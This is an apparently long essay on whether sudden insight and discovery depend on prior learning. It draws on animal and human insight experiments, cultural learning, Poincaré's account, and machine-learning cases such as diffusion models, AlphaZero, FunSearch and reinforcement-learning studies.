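Gwern made a more radical suggestion in April 2024, which reached its present form in June 2026. The human brain has perhaps a hundred times as many connections as a large language model has weights, and it learns from much less text. Gwern thinks this combination is why the brain learns so well. A modest network trained on an enormous amount of text quickly finds a mixture of memorised facts and shortcuts that predicts well, and then gets stuck there. Gwern proposes training a network of 10 trillion to 100 trillion weights on only about 100 million carefully varied words, while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Large adjustments would throw the network out of its memorised solution, which Gwern calls catapulting, and small ones would let it settle into a better one.

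The idea was inspired by an effect called grokking. Small networks that learn arithmetic from examples sometimes memorise the examples first and fail on every new problem. After much more training, they find a general method and begin to solve new problems too. A catapulted language model should likewise do badly for most of its training, and it should remember little of its text. Gwern sees the same pattern in people, who forget almost all of their early childhood. The Russian mnemonist Solomon Shereshevsky, who forgot almost nothing, had trouble recognising faces because they kept changing. However, childhood amnesia has other possible explanations, and one unusual man is weak evidence for a general link between forgetting and learning.

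A commenter in *Scaling Hypothesis 2*, a forum discussion of the essay, raised an objection from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It uses a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to the results of training many language models, known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the average prediction penalty, N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens, and A, B and E are constants. When developers divide their computation optimally between N and D, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the size term. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 with no loss of accuracy, so D could shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. If the law holds, even an infinitely large network would reduce the data needed by less than a factor of ten, but the gap to explain is a factor of thousands at least.

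Gwern replied that the law describes one training recipe, which its designers tuned to save computation rather than data, and that other recipes have already done better. This is fair, because an extrapolation from one way of training can't set a limit for all the others. But it isn't evidence that catapulting works, and nobody has tested the idea at anything like the proposed size. Gwern suggests starting with small models and the hardest arithmetic problems, where a better recipe should produce faster improvement even if the average score is worse.

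Patel's other point is harder to answer. Pretraining already gives a model the equivalent of evolution and childhood, yet the model still needs far more examples than an educated person does to learn a new programming language. This fits Sutskever's view that people have a better way of learning.

### Know-how that nobody worked out alone

A child's 100 million words are also unusually good data, because they contain much that other people have already discovered. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that learning from others in this way is the main reason for our species' success. In his view, people's real talent is for copying know-how that has built up over generations, and without it individuals would not be clever enough to survive in most of the places where people live.

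Henrich's evidence includes cases of European explorers who lost their supplies. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers later gathered and ground the fern but didn't know the full method of preparing it, which removes an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. They ate several pounds a day, grew weaker and died. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

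Such a method works even if nobody understands it. Bitter manioc, a staple root crop in the Amazon, contains cyanide. Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, so the other steps seem unnecessary. An intelligent person who relied on their own experience might skip them and feel fine for years while slowly being poisoned. They would be safer copying their mother.

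*Limits to Learning*, a forum essay that builds on Henrich's book, goes much further, putting the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none". A 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues seems at first to support this. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got 74 per cent and the apes about 35.

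The result fits Henrich's view that humans are specialists in learning from others. But the children were toddlers, while many of the chimpanzees were much closer to maturity. Children later become far better at physical reasoning, and the study can't show how much of that comes from culture and how much from having a brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Critics have also pointed out that the children were tested by members of their own species in the social tasks and had grown up among people who point at things.

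Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested whether a technology can improve without anybody understanding it better. They built a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes. Participants positioned the weights to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each person had five attempts and passed their last two designs, with the speeds, to the next person. Across fourteen chains of five people, the average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour to about 146, close to the maximum of 154. The researchers also asked everyone to predict which of two wheels would be faster. The last people in the chains were no better at this than the first.

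In another set of chains, people could also pass on a written theory. This improved neither the wheels nor anyone's overall understanding. Most people had noticed only one of the two factors that matter, either how far the weights are from the centre or how they are balanced at the start. Successors who inherited such a partial theory tried fewer designs that would have revealed the other factor.

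### Where new know-how comes from

Someone still has to come up with what others copy. The wheel got faster because people kept trying changes and kept the ones that worked. But they could only slide weights on a wheel that Derex and colleagues had supplied, and doing that could not have produced an engine.

The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 why copying alone doesn't make a population better off. Suppose that knowing how to find food is worth 10 units, and that working it out for oneself takes 4 units of effort, so an independent learner gains 6. A copier avoids that effort and gains the full 10 if the copied method still works, but gains nothing if the environment has changed. While copiers are rare, most of them copy someone who has checked the method recently, and they do very well. As they spread, more of them copy other copiers, and more of what they copy is out of date.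 Copying stops spreading when its average gain has fallen to 6, and the population is then no better off than it was without copying. It does better if people can copy first and experiment when the result disappoints them. Each generation can then start from what the last one found, which is roughly how scientists work. Simultaneous discoveries show that more than one person is often ready to take the next step.

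Language models depend on culture to an extreme degree, since nearly all their pretraining text is something a person chose to write down. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued in 2023 that such models are good at passing on what people already know and poor at adding to it. To test this, they described problems that called for an unusual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, a teapot and a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but only the teapot helps, because you can trace its round base. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85 per cent of the time and adults about 95 per cent. GPT-4, the best of the models, chose it about 76 per cent of the time, and an older model less than 10 per cent. Most of the models did better when they only had to say which objects belong together.

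This was a finding about the models of 2023, and the paper's title ended with "(Yet)". GPT-4 was already within ten points of the children. Today's models would probably get nearly all of these questions right, but the questions have been in print for three years, so a high score might come partly from the models having read them. Work on problems without a published answer is better evidence. Qiushi Engine had to think of new ways to train a small model, test them and drop the ones that failed, and in September 2026 its model was ahead of every other team's on the public BabyLM leaderboard. It started from methods that people had published, as a human team would have done.

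## How sudden insight arises

New know-how starts with an idea, and people often report that the idea simply came to them. Psychologists use the word "insight" for a solution that arrives suddenly, usually after the person sees the problem in a new way. Insight is probably the best evidence for untrained thought, because the thinker can't point to any steps that led to the answer. But people may not notice the steps, and they may have learned what they needed for the solution years earlier. The most direct way to test whether insight depends on earlier learning is to study animals, because an experimenter can decide what each animal learns and then see which ones have the insight.

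### Apes with boxes and sticks

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War. In one test, described in *The Mentality of Apes* (1925), he hung a banana out of reach in the corner of a room and left a wooden box a few metres away. Six chimpanzees jumped for the fruit but couldn't reach it. One of them, Sultan, gave up and paced about, then suddenly stopped in front of the box, tipped it towards the banana and sprang from it. He did this about five minutes after Köhler hung up the fruit, but within a few seconds of stopping at the box.

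Köhler thought that an ape who acted so smoothly must have grasped how the parts of the situation fitted together. But he also recorded tests that went less smoothly. Koko, a young chimpanzee who had played with a box earlier the same day, dragged it under some fruit within a quarter of an hour. A few minutes later Köhler moved the fruit, and Koko couldn't do it again. Over the following days Koko ignored the box, stared at it, or kicked it in a rage. He next succeeded 19 days after the first time, and from then on he could always do it.

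Stacking two boxes was harder still. On 28 January Sultan fetched a second box, waved it above the first, then hurled it against the wall. On 8 February he stacked the boxes, but the next day he stood over them in confusion again. He stacked them reliably only after several more attempts, during which Köhler sometimes built the stack for him. Köhler concluded that the apes easily saw that a second box would help, but found it extremely difficult to make one box stay on top of another. Retellings often describe these attempts as a single moment of inspiration.

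Köhler also knew little about what his chimpanzees had done before he met them. Paul Schiller reported in 1952 that chimpanzees stack boxes and fit sticks together in play, even when there is no food to reach, so some of what looked like reasoning may have been an inherited way of handling objects.

In 1945 Herbert Birch tested young chimpanzees whose histories he knew. He put food out of reach beyond the bars, with a hoe they could use to rake it in. Most of them failed. Birch then left sticks in their enclosure for three days, and the chimpanzees played with them. When he tested them again, every one raked in the food within 20 seconds (Bandini and Tennie, 2020, *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*). Birch concluded that insight combines skills an animal already has into a new pattern.

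Birch's chimpanzees had also seen the problem once before, which might have helped them. Ebel and Call (2018) used a better design in *The interplay of prior experience and motivation in great ape problem-solving*. They gave 25 apes a box with a tube on top, and dropping a stone down the tube made a platform inside collapse. About half the apes could first play with the empty box for four sessions, while the others started with a banana pellet on the platform. Once food was added, the apes that had explored the empty box got it faster than the others, because they had already learned what the stone did, without any reward.

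### Monkeys that learned to learn

Harry Harlow showed in 1949 that the ability to solve problems suddenly can come from long practice. He gave eight monkeys a choice between two objects, one of which always had food under it. After several trials he brought out a new pair, and he continued through 344 pairs. On the first trial with each pair, a monkey could only guess. From the second trial on, it could choose correctly every time by keeping to the same object if it had found food and switching if it hadn't.

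In Harlow's experiments, monkeys learned the early problems slowly, and their second choice was hardly better than a guess. By the end, their second choice was right well over 90 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the last few problems would have thought the monkeys understood each one immediately. Harlow concluded that animals can gradually learn insight, which is a form of meta-learning.

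### Pigeons with a box and a banana

Pigeons don't normally push boxes or climb on them, so an experimenter can be fairly sure where they learned to do so. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, repeated Köhler's test with 11 birds. They taught some birds to push a small box towards a green spot on the wall. Separately, with the box fixed to the floor, they taught birds to climb on it and peck a toy banana overhead. Most birds also learned that jumping or flying at the banana was useless. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood elsewhere, and there was no green spot.

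| What the birds had learned | Birds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards a spot, climbing and pecking, not jumping | 4 | All solved it, three of them within two minutes and one after 24 |
| The same, except that they could still try jumping | 1 | Solved it after about 7 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking, pushing in no particular direction | 2 | Pushed the box all over the floor, and one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
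| Climbing and pecking only | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking only, with the box already under the banana | 2 | Stretched for the banana and gave up |

The three fast birds behaved very much like Sultan. Each stretched towards the banana, looked back and forth between it and the box, and then rather suddenly began pushing the box in the right direction. The slow bird had been working under bright film lights, and solved the problem within four minutes after the researchers dimmed them. None of the birds had ever received food for pushing the box towards a banana.

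Epstein and colleagues explain the performance one moment at a time. The bird's training has made it give up on reaching the banana directly, so it turns to the box. This resembles the situation in which it learned to push, so it pushes the box. Once the box is under the banana, the scene matches the one in which it learned to climb and peck, so it climbs and pecks. It is less clear why the bird pushes the box towards the banana, since it had learned to push towards a spot. Birds that had never pecked the banana for food didn't do this, but they began to once they had learned to peck it. It seems that the banana had to matter to the bird before it could replace the spot as the target.

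Cook and Fowler (2013), in *'Insight' in pigeons*, tested whether pigeons understand why the box helps. They first repeated the result with two birds, which took 128 and 166 seconds. One of them had failed an earlier test by pushing the box around for 20 minutes without stopping, because its training hadn't taught it to stop. They then offered two boxes, one with a flat top and one with a funnel sticking up that made it impossible to stand on. A pigeon that understood the problem should have ignored the one with the funnel, but the birds moved both boxes around the arena. One bird never reached the banana. The other reached it in all three of its tests, but in one of them it moved the useless box 302 centimetres and the useful one only 183. The same bird took 24 seconds to reach the banana when it had only the useful box.

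Only a few birds took part in these experiments. Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman*, moved the problem to a touchscreen, where pigeons pecked to steer a character to a banana. The birds learned separately to go around barriers and to use portals, which carried the character across the screen. Only three of the eight birds completed the training, but those three mostly combined the two skills well on their first attempt at new puzzles. They didn't pause before starting the first puzzle. In a later puzzle that could be solved without portals, one bird went through them 11 times before heading for the banana.

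So a solution can be sudden, smooth and new to the animal without the animal understanding it. This counts against Köhler's view that smoothness is a sign of understanding, although chimpanzees may well understand more than pigeons do. It counts even more against the idea of untrained insight, because the researchers could largely predict from each bird's training whether it would have the "insight".

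### Whether people can feel a solution coming

Psychologists also study insight by asking people to report on their own thinking. In 1987 Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked volunteers to work on algebra problems and insight puzzles, and to rate every 15 seconds how close they felt to the answer, from cold to hot. The ratings climbed steadily for algebra but stayed fairly flat for insight puzzles until just before the solution. Volunteers could also predict which algebra problems they would solve, but not which puzzles.

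This supports the everyday description of insight and counts against the view that people solve such puzzles by conscious steps and then forget them. But the ratings measure only the progress people notice. In 1990, Kenneth Bowers and colleagues found signs of unnoticed progress. They showed people two sets of three words, one in which every word had a link to the same fourth word and one in which the words had nothing in common. People who couldn't find the linking word still picked the linked set more often than chance, because something in their memory was already responding to the answer before they knew what it was.

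### A puzzle made of matchsticks

Stellan Ohlsson proposed that people get stuck on such puzzles because they represent them in the wrong way, and that insight comes when the representation changes. He and Günther Knoblich tested this with false sums in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which people had to correct by moving one stick. Here is one of the harder ones:

III = III + III

Most people try to change the numbers. Taking a stick from the left gives II = IIII + III, and moving one the other way gives IIII = II + III, neither of which is true. No way of rearranging the numerals works. The answer is to take the upright stick from the plus sign and lay it flat, which turns the plus into a second equals sign:

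III = III = III

To find the solution, a person has to drop two assumptions: that the signs stay fixed and that a sum has only one equals sign. Ohlsson calls this relaxing a constraint. Other puzzles require people to break up something they normally see as a whole. In XI = III + III, tilting one stick turns the X into a V and gives VI = III + III. Readers miss this because they see X as a single symbol rather than two crossed sticks.

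Both obstacles come from schooling. In ordinary arithmetic, the signs stay fixed and there is no reason to take an X apart. In 2005, Carlo Reverberi and colleagues reported that 82 per cent of patients with damage to the outer part of the frontal lobes solved the hardest matchstick problems, compared with 43 per cent of healthy people. They proposed that this region normally narrows the options a person considers, using what has worked before, so the patients were freer to try something strange. The patients still needed to know Roman numerals and what an equals sign means.

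### What happens in the brain

In *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity* (2025), Becker, Sommer and Cabeza looked directly for a change of representation by scanning the brains of 31 people as they tried to recognise objects in pictures reduced to black and white patches. Such a picture looks meaningless until the viewer suddenly sees, say, a dog, and then it is hard to see anything else. The volunteers pressed a button when they had an answer and rated how sudden, pleasant and certain it felt. The researchers combined these ratings into one measure of insight.

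They then compared the pattern of brain activity half a second after the picture appeared with the pattern at the button press. In two areas of the visual cortex that help recognise objects, the pattern changed more when the insight was stronger. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, were also more active. Five days later, the odds that someone remembered a solution were about twice as high if it had come with strong insight.

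The measure of insight included certainty, so strong insight may partly just mean that the person saw the object more clearly. Finding an object in a picture also differs from proving a theorem, although people who felt strong insight with the pictures tended to feel it with anagrams too. Still, the experience is as sudden as any other insight, even though nobody could find the dog in the patches without already knowing what dogs look like.

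The feeling of insight also didn't reliably mean an answer was right. About 65 per cent of correct answers came with strong insight, but so did 40 per cent of wrong ones. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed in 2020 that the feeling from solving one problem can even affect judgments about something else. People were more inclined to believe a statement if they had to unscramble a word in it, although solving an anagram is no evidence that the statement is true.

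### Poincaré on the omnibus

The most famous report of insight in mathematics is Henri Poincaré's. In a 1908 lecture he described how he had discovered what he called Fuchsian functions, nearly thirty years earlier. These are relatives of the sine, which repeats itself whenever its input grows by 2π. A Fuchsian function f repeats under a more complicated family of changes:

f((az + b)/(cz + d)) = f(z)

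where z is a complex number and a, b, c and d can take many different sets of values.

For a fortnight Poincaré tried to prove that no such functions could exist. He sat at his desk for an hour or two every day, tried many combinations and got nowhere. One evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep. Ideas collided until some locked together, and by morning he had shown that one class of these functions did exist. He then left on a geological excursion and stopped thinking about mathematics. As he put his foot on the step of an omnibus, he realized that the changes in the formula were the same as those that move a shape without distorting it in non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, carried on with a conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

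In 1926, Graham Wallas used Poincaré's account to divide creative thinking into preparation, incubation (a period away from the problem), illumination and verification. Poincaré said that such flashes come only after days of deliberate effort that seems to have been wasted, and that his feeling of certainty sometimes turned out to be wrong.

Poincaré saw that two things he already knew were the same. He had started from papers by Lazarus Fuchs on differential equations, and non-Euclidean geometry was about fifty years old. His insight fits Oppenheimer's view that discoveries begin with an analogy to something familiar.

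What happened in between is less clear. Poincaré believed that his mind had gone on combining ideas unconsciously. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod reviewed 117 studies of incubation in 2009 and found that a break helps modestly on average. But a break could help without unconscious work, by letting people forget a bad approach or rest. Poincaré thought rest could not be the full explanation, but his account is one man's memory of events decades earlier and can't settle the question.

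### Variation and selection in thought

Poincaré's picture of colliding ideas resembles natural selection, and in 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell built a theory on this resemblance. He argued that every real gain in knowledge needs a way to produce variants, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to keep those selected. In creative thought, the variants are ideas. The thinker tests them against some mental standard and becomes aware mainly of those that pass, which would explain why the answer seems to come from nowhere.

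Campbell called the variation "blind", which is a weaker condition than being random. A radar that sweeps the whole sky in a regular pattern is blind in this sense because it doesn't point towards aeroplanes more often than anywhere else. Thinkers are blind to the extent that they can't tell in advance which of their ideas will work.

Dean Keith Simonton, who also worked on multiple discoveries, later put this into a formula. The creativity of an idea is

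c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

where p is the probability that the thinker comes up with the idea straight away, u is how useful it is, and v is how far the thinker already knows that it is useful. All three run from 0 to 1. A perfectly useful idea with p and v both at 0.9 scores 0.01, because it is routine. With both at 0.1 it scores 0.81. Creative ideas therefore always involve a good deal of blindness, but only because Simonton has defined creativity that way. The formula makes the theory clearer without being evidence for it.

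Scientists' careers provide better evidence. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues studied nearly 2,900 physicists and found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence of their publications. This suggests that experience didn't teach physicists which of their ideas would succeed, because otherwise their most cited papers would tend to come late. But the researchers also found that some physicists consistently wrote more influential papers than others, so good scientists differ from average ones in more than how many papers they write.

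Critics object that expert guesses are far from blind. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot found that the best chess players examined better moves than weaker players did, but not many more of them. Herbert Simon illustrated the advantage with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries complete combinations needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks faintly at the right setting, the burglar needs to try only about 500 settings on average. Experts have learned to recognize similar signs that they are on the right track, and someone who can't recognize them could not make up for it through blind variation in one lifetime.

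Campbell replied that people do use knowledge to narrow the search, but that this knowledge came from earlier rounds of blind variation and selection, some of them in evolution. He may be right, but then his theory is mostly about where knowledge came from, and explains little about what a trained mathematician does when working on a problem. It seems safest to say that experts guess blindly only within the very small range of possibilities that their training leaves open. Poincaré held a similar view, comparing the inventor to an examiner who sees only candidates who have passed an earlier exam.

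### When experience gets in the way

If insight depends on what people have learned, more experience should help, but sometimes it does the opposite. Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 with puzzles about water jars. In one, jar A holds 21 units, B holds 127 and C holds 3, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill B, pour off enough to fill A once, and then enough to fill C twice:

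127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring out an amount of water with three jars, A, B and C, all solvable by B − A − 2C. The next puzzle had jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18. The old method works (39 − 15 − 6 = 18), but it is much easier to fill A and C and add them. Nearly everyone who hadn't done the practice puzzles saw this, while most people who had done them kept using the long method.

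He also included a puzzle with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The old method gives 42 here, but 28 − 3 gives 25. In one comparison, 58 per cent of the practised schoolchildren failed to solve the puzzle. When the experimenters told a group of 98 children that the test was timed and would affect their grades, only three solved it.

Apes get stuck in a similar way. Ebel and Call describe a task in which chimpanzees had to spit water into a tube to make a peanut float within reach. Some managed it only after the researchers gave them a new water dispenser, perhaps because they thought of the old one as something to drink from.

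This gives the sceptics some support, because training can hide a simple answer and a newcomer may see what an expert misses. But the newcomers in Luchins's experiment did so well because they fell back on subtraction, which they had practised for years. The five puzzles had led the others to strongly expect one method to work, which kept them from seeing a simpler one. So people who have an insight are usually escaping one recent or very strong habit, rather than their training in general.

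### Sudden changes from small steps

Another argument for a special faculty of insight is that learning by practice seems gradual, so a sudden improvement ought to have some other cause. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving the same task to 99 people and 99 very small neural networks.

Participants watched a cloud of moving dots and learned from feedback which of two keys to press. At first only the direction of movement predicted the right key, and it was often hard to see. Partway through, the colour of the dots began to predict it too, but nobody told the participants. Someone who noticed could suddenly do well even when the movement was almost invisible. The researchers called an improvement sudden if it was steeper than any they saw in a control group, for whom colour never became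 useful. By this standard, 49 of the 99 participants improved suddenly, after delays that varied widely.

Each network had two inputs, one for movement and one for colour. It multiplied each input by a weight and by a second number called a gate, then added the results. After every trial, the training software adjusted the weights and gates slightly to reduce the error. It also pushed both gates towards zero by a fixed amount, so a gate could stay open only if its input was useful enough, and it added a little random noise to each adjustment. The training rule never changed and included no special mechanism for insight, yet 46 of the 99 networks improved suddenly.

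The explanation lies in the multiplication. While colour was useless, the push towards zero kept its gate shut, but noise made the colour weight drift. That had no effect on the network's answers, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. When colour became useful, the average change in the colour gate per trial was proportional to

0.22 × w × e − 0.07

where w is the colour weight, e is the size of the error, 0.22 is the strength of the colour signal and 0.07 is the push towards zero. The gate opens only if w × e is greater than about 0.32. In the networks that later switched, the colour weight averaged 1.2 at the moment colour became useful, so an error of 0.27 was enough. In the others it averaged 0.4, and the error had to be 0.8. Once the gate starts to open, the weight grows faster, which in turn opens the gate faster, and the network's behaviour changes within a few dozen trials.

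Löwe and colleagues call the drifted weights "silent knowledge". When they gave new networks the larger weights from the start, the share of networks that showed a sudden switch rose from 46 to 71 per cent. Without any noise, no network switched suddenly. But the weights were closer to a lucky starting point than to knowledge, since they had drifted at random before colour was relevant to the task.

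This one example is enough to refute the claim that gradual learning can't produce a sudden change in behaviour. But the researchers don't suggest that the networks had an aha experience, or that brains work exactly like this. The pattern also depended on their choice of penalty. Networks with a gentler penalty, or none, all learned to use colour, and did so sooner. The networks didn't have to invent anything either, because colour was one of only two inputs.

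We should expect sudden changes wherever an answer needs several parts. A combination lock stays shut until the last digit is right. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms gained nothing from having 19 of 20 connections correct. A mathematician may spend years learning the parts of a proof and then complete it while stepping onto a bus. We can infer from the suddenness when the last part was found, but not where any of the parts came from.

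That removes an argument for untrained insight, but it doesn't prove that training explains every insight. The pigeons had recently learned exactly the skills they needed and not much else, whereas Poincaré had to connect two subjects out of everything he knew. Nobody has run a controlled experiment to measure how much of mathematicians' ability to do this comes from practice, inheritance or luck.

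## How trained machines find results that were not in their data

Machines are better than people for testing the sceptics' premise that a system that learns from data can only reproduce the patterns in that data. Engineers can record everything a machine learned from, change one thing and retrain it to see what difference that makes. They can't remove one of a mathematician's experiences to see whether an insight disappears.

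### Pictures made from old patches

In theory, the premise is true of diffusion models, which include most image generators. Developers add random noise to training pictures and train a network to estimate the clean picture from the noisy one. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, following the network's estimates.

For a noisy picture x, the best possible estimate is an average of all the training pictures, in which each picture y has a weight proportional to

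exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − y‖² adds up the squared differences between pixels and σ is the amount of noise. Suppose this sum is 100 for one training picture and 110 for another. When σ is 10, the two weights are almost equal and the estimate is a blur of both pictures. When σ is 1, the nearer picture has about 150 times the weight of the other. As the noise disappears, a perfectly trained network would therefore end up copying one of its training pictures exactly.

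Diffusion models produce new pictures, and in 2024 Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli explained why this happens when the models use convolutional networks. These networks estimate each pixel from a small patch around it, and they apply the same rule everywhere, regardless of where the patch is in the picture. Under these two limitations, the best estimate for each pixel comes from comparing its patch with every patch in every training picture. Different corners of the new picture can therefore end up matching patches from different training pictures. Neighbouring patches overlap and have to agree, so the result is a mosaic that looks right locally and may be new as a whole. With only 16 regions and 1,000 possible patches for each, there would be 10⁴⁸ combinations, although the need for neighbours to match would rule out most of them.

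Kamb and Ganguli turned this into a formula with no trained weights, calibrating only the patch size at each level of noise. When they gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise, the formula's picture typically accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the network's picture. The theory also explains why such networks draw garments with an extra sleeve or trouser leg, since each patch is too small to show how many the garment already has. For networks with attention, a mechanism that connects distant parts of a picture, the figure fell to about three quarters, so the theory covers only part of what modern generators do.

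The novelty here comes from an inductive bias that keeps the network from fitting its data perfectly. The network only recombines parts of its data, and nothing in the process checks whether the result is good, so a new result can be a flawed one, such as a shirt with three sleeves.

### Games that nobody had played

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess without human games by checking its network's judgments against a search and the results of games. The network took in a position and output a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program explored about 800 continuations, concentrating on moves to which the network gave a high probability or that had turned out well so far. This search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The software then adjusted the network to bring its first choice closer to what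 the search had found and its estimate closer to how the game ended, which improved later searches.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its first games were nearly random. After nine hours and 44 million of these games, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero that did not appear in human games and taught them to four grandmasters, who all became better at puzzles based on those ideas.

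AlphaZero learned everything from data it generated by playing against itself, so a system that learns from examples does not have to be limited to what people have recorded. But AlphaZero needed the rules of the game to determine what each move would lead to and who had won. A chemist has no such rules for an untested reaction and has to run the experiment.

AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, did start from human games, but its search could find strong moves that people would rarely play. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of the game, that commentators first took for a mistake. The part of the program trained on human games had estimated the chance of a person playing there at about 1 in 10,000. The search still rated the move highly, and AlphaGo won the game.

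### A thousand attempts and a verifier

Language models can search in a simpler way, by making many attempts and keeping the one that works. If a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Generating a thousand answers doesn't help without a verifier. One of them is correct, but somebody who picks at random still has only one chance in a thousand of choosing it.

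The verifier also has to be very accurate. If only one attempt in a thousand is right and the verifier wrongly passes 1 per cent of the bad ones, it will pass, on average, about ten wrong answers for every right one. Machines have made such rapid progress in mathematics partly because a proof checker almost never passes a bad proof.

Finding a long answer takes more than repeated attempts at the whole thing. If a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a million. If a verifier checks each step before the model goes on, the proof takes about 40 tries at single steps. Herbert Simon described the same advantage for a burglar opening a safe whose dials each click at the correct setting.

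In 2023, researchers at DeepMind used this approach on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a grid with three positions along each dimension without any three lying on a line. The largest known set in eight dimensions had 496 points. In their system, FunSearch, a language model wrote short programs that built sets of points, a verifier ran and scored them, and the best programs went back to the model as the basis for its next attempts. After about a million programs, FunSearch found a set of 512 points. The model was mediocre even by the standards of the time, and most of its programs were useless, but the verifier scored them exactly.

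The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model's attempts usually are not. If the model misinterprets a problem once, it may make the same mistake in all of a thousand attempts. Even if they were independent, a thousand attempts would raise a one-in-a-trillion chance of success only to about one in a billion.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything

Unlike search alone, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. Researchers disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

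Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly makes a language model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, rather than teaching it to find new ones. They used a measure called pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. In an invented example, a model solves an easy problem 50 per cent of the time and a hard one 1 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it solves the easy one 90 per cent of the time and the hard one 0.1 per cent. Averaged over the two problems, the trained model does better with one attempt at each, but the original does better with 100.

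| | Average success with 1 attempt | Average success with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 61% |

The trained model looks better to anyone who asks once, although it has almost lost the ability to solve the hard problem.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training, using several model sizes and problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models usually overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. On one set of university-level science problems, the original version of a large model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The original models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. Copying solutions from a stronger model, however, did extend the range of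 problems a model could solve.

The first reply is that the original models sometimes succeeded by luck. Answers in one popular mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions and found valid reasoning even on hard problems, but could not read them all. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted only answers with correct reasoning, as judged by another model, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts.

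Another reply is that the training was too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the original had failed no matter how many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the original was weak, and small or absent where it was already strong.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues came closest to observing a new ability form. They invented functions that change strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model also improved at chains of three or more functions, which it had never practised. A model that learned from correct worked examples of the same two-function problems did not show this improvement on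 longer chains. The new ability was a way of combining old ones, much as the pigeons did with the box and the banana.

Aayush Karan and Yilun Du showed in late 2025 that a model can get much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without further training. They sampled from the original model in a way that favours answers that were already more probable, by raising each probability to a power. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 0.84 and 0.16. On several tests, this did about as well as reinforcement learning.

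Part of this dispute is about what "able" means. A language model gives every text some probability above zero, including a proof of any theorem that has one, so in the strictest sense reinforcement learning can never add a possibility. But a model that would find a proof once in 10³⁰ attempts can't find it in practice, and training that raises the chance to one in a hundred has given it an ability by any useful standard. Yue and colleagues are probably right about short training on familiar kinds of problems. Their results are weaker evidence about training at the largest laboratories, where runs are far longer and more varied.

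Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur, so a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Developers have to start with problems the model sometimes solves and move on to harder ones, as schools do.

### Whether imitation alone can discover

Sutton objected that a system that only imitates can't tell which of its new ideas are good. The extra sleeves support his objection, as does AlphaGo's 37th move, which imitation alone would almost never have produced.

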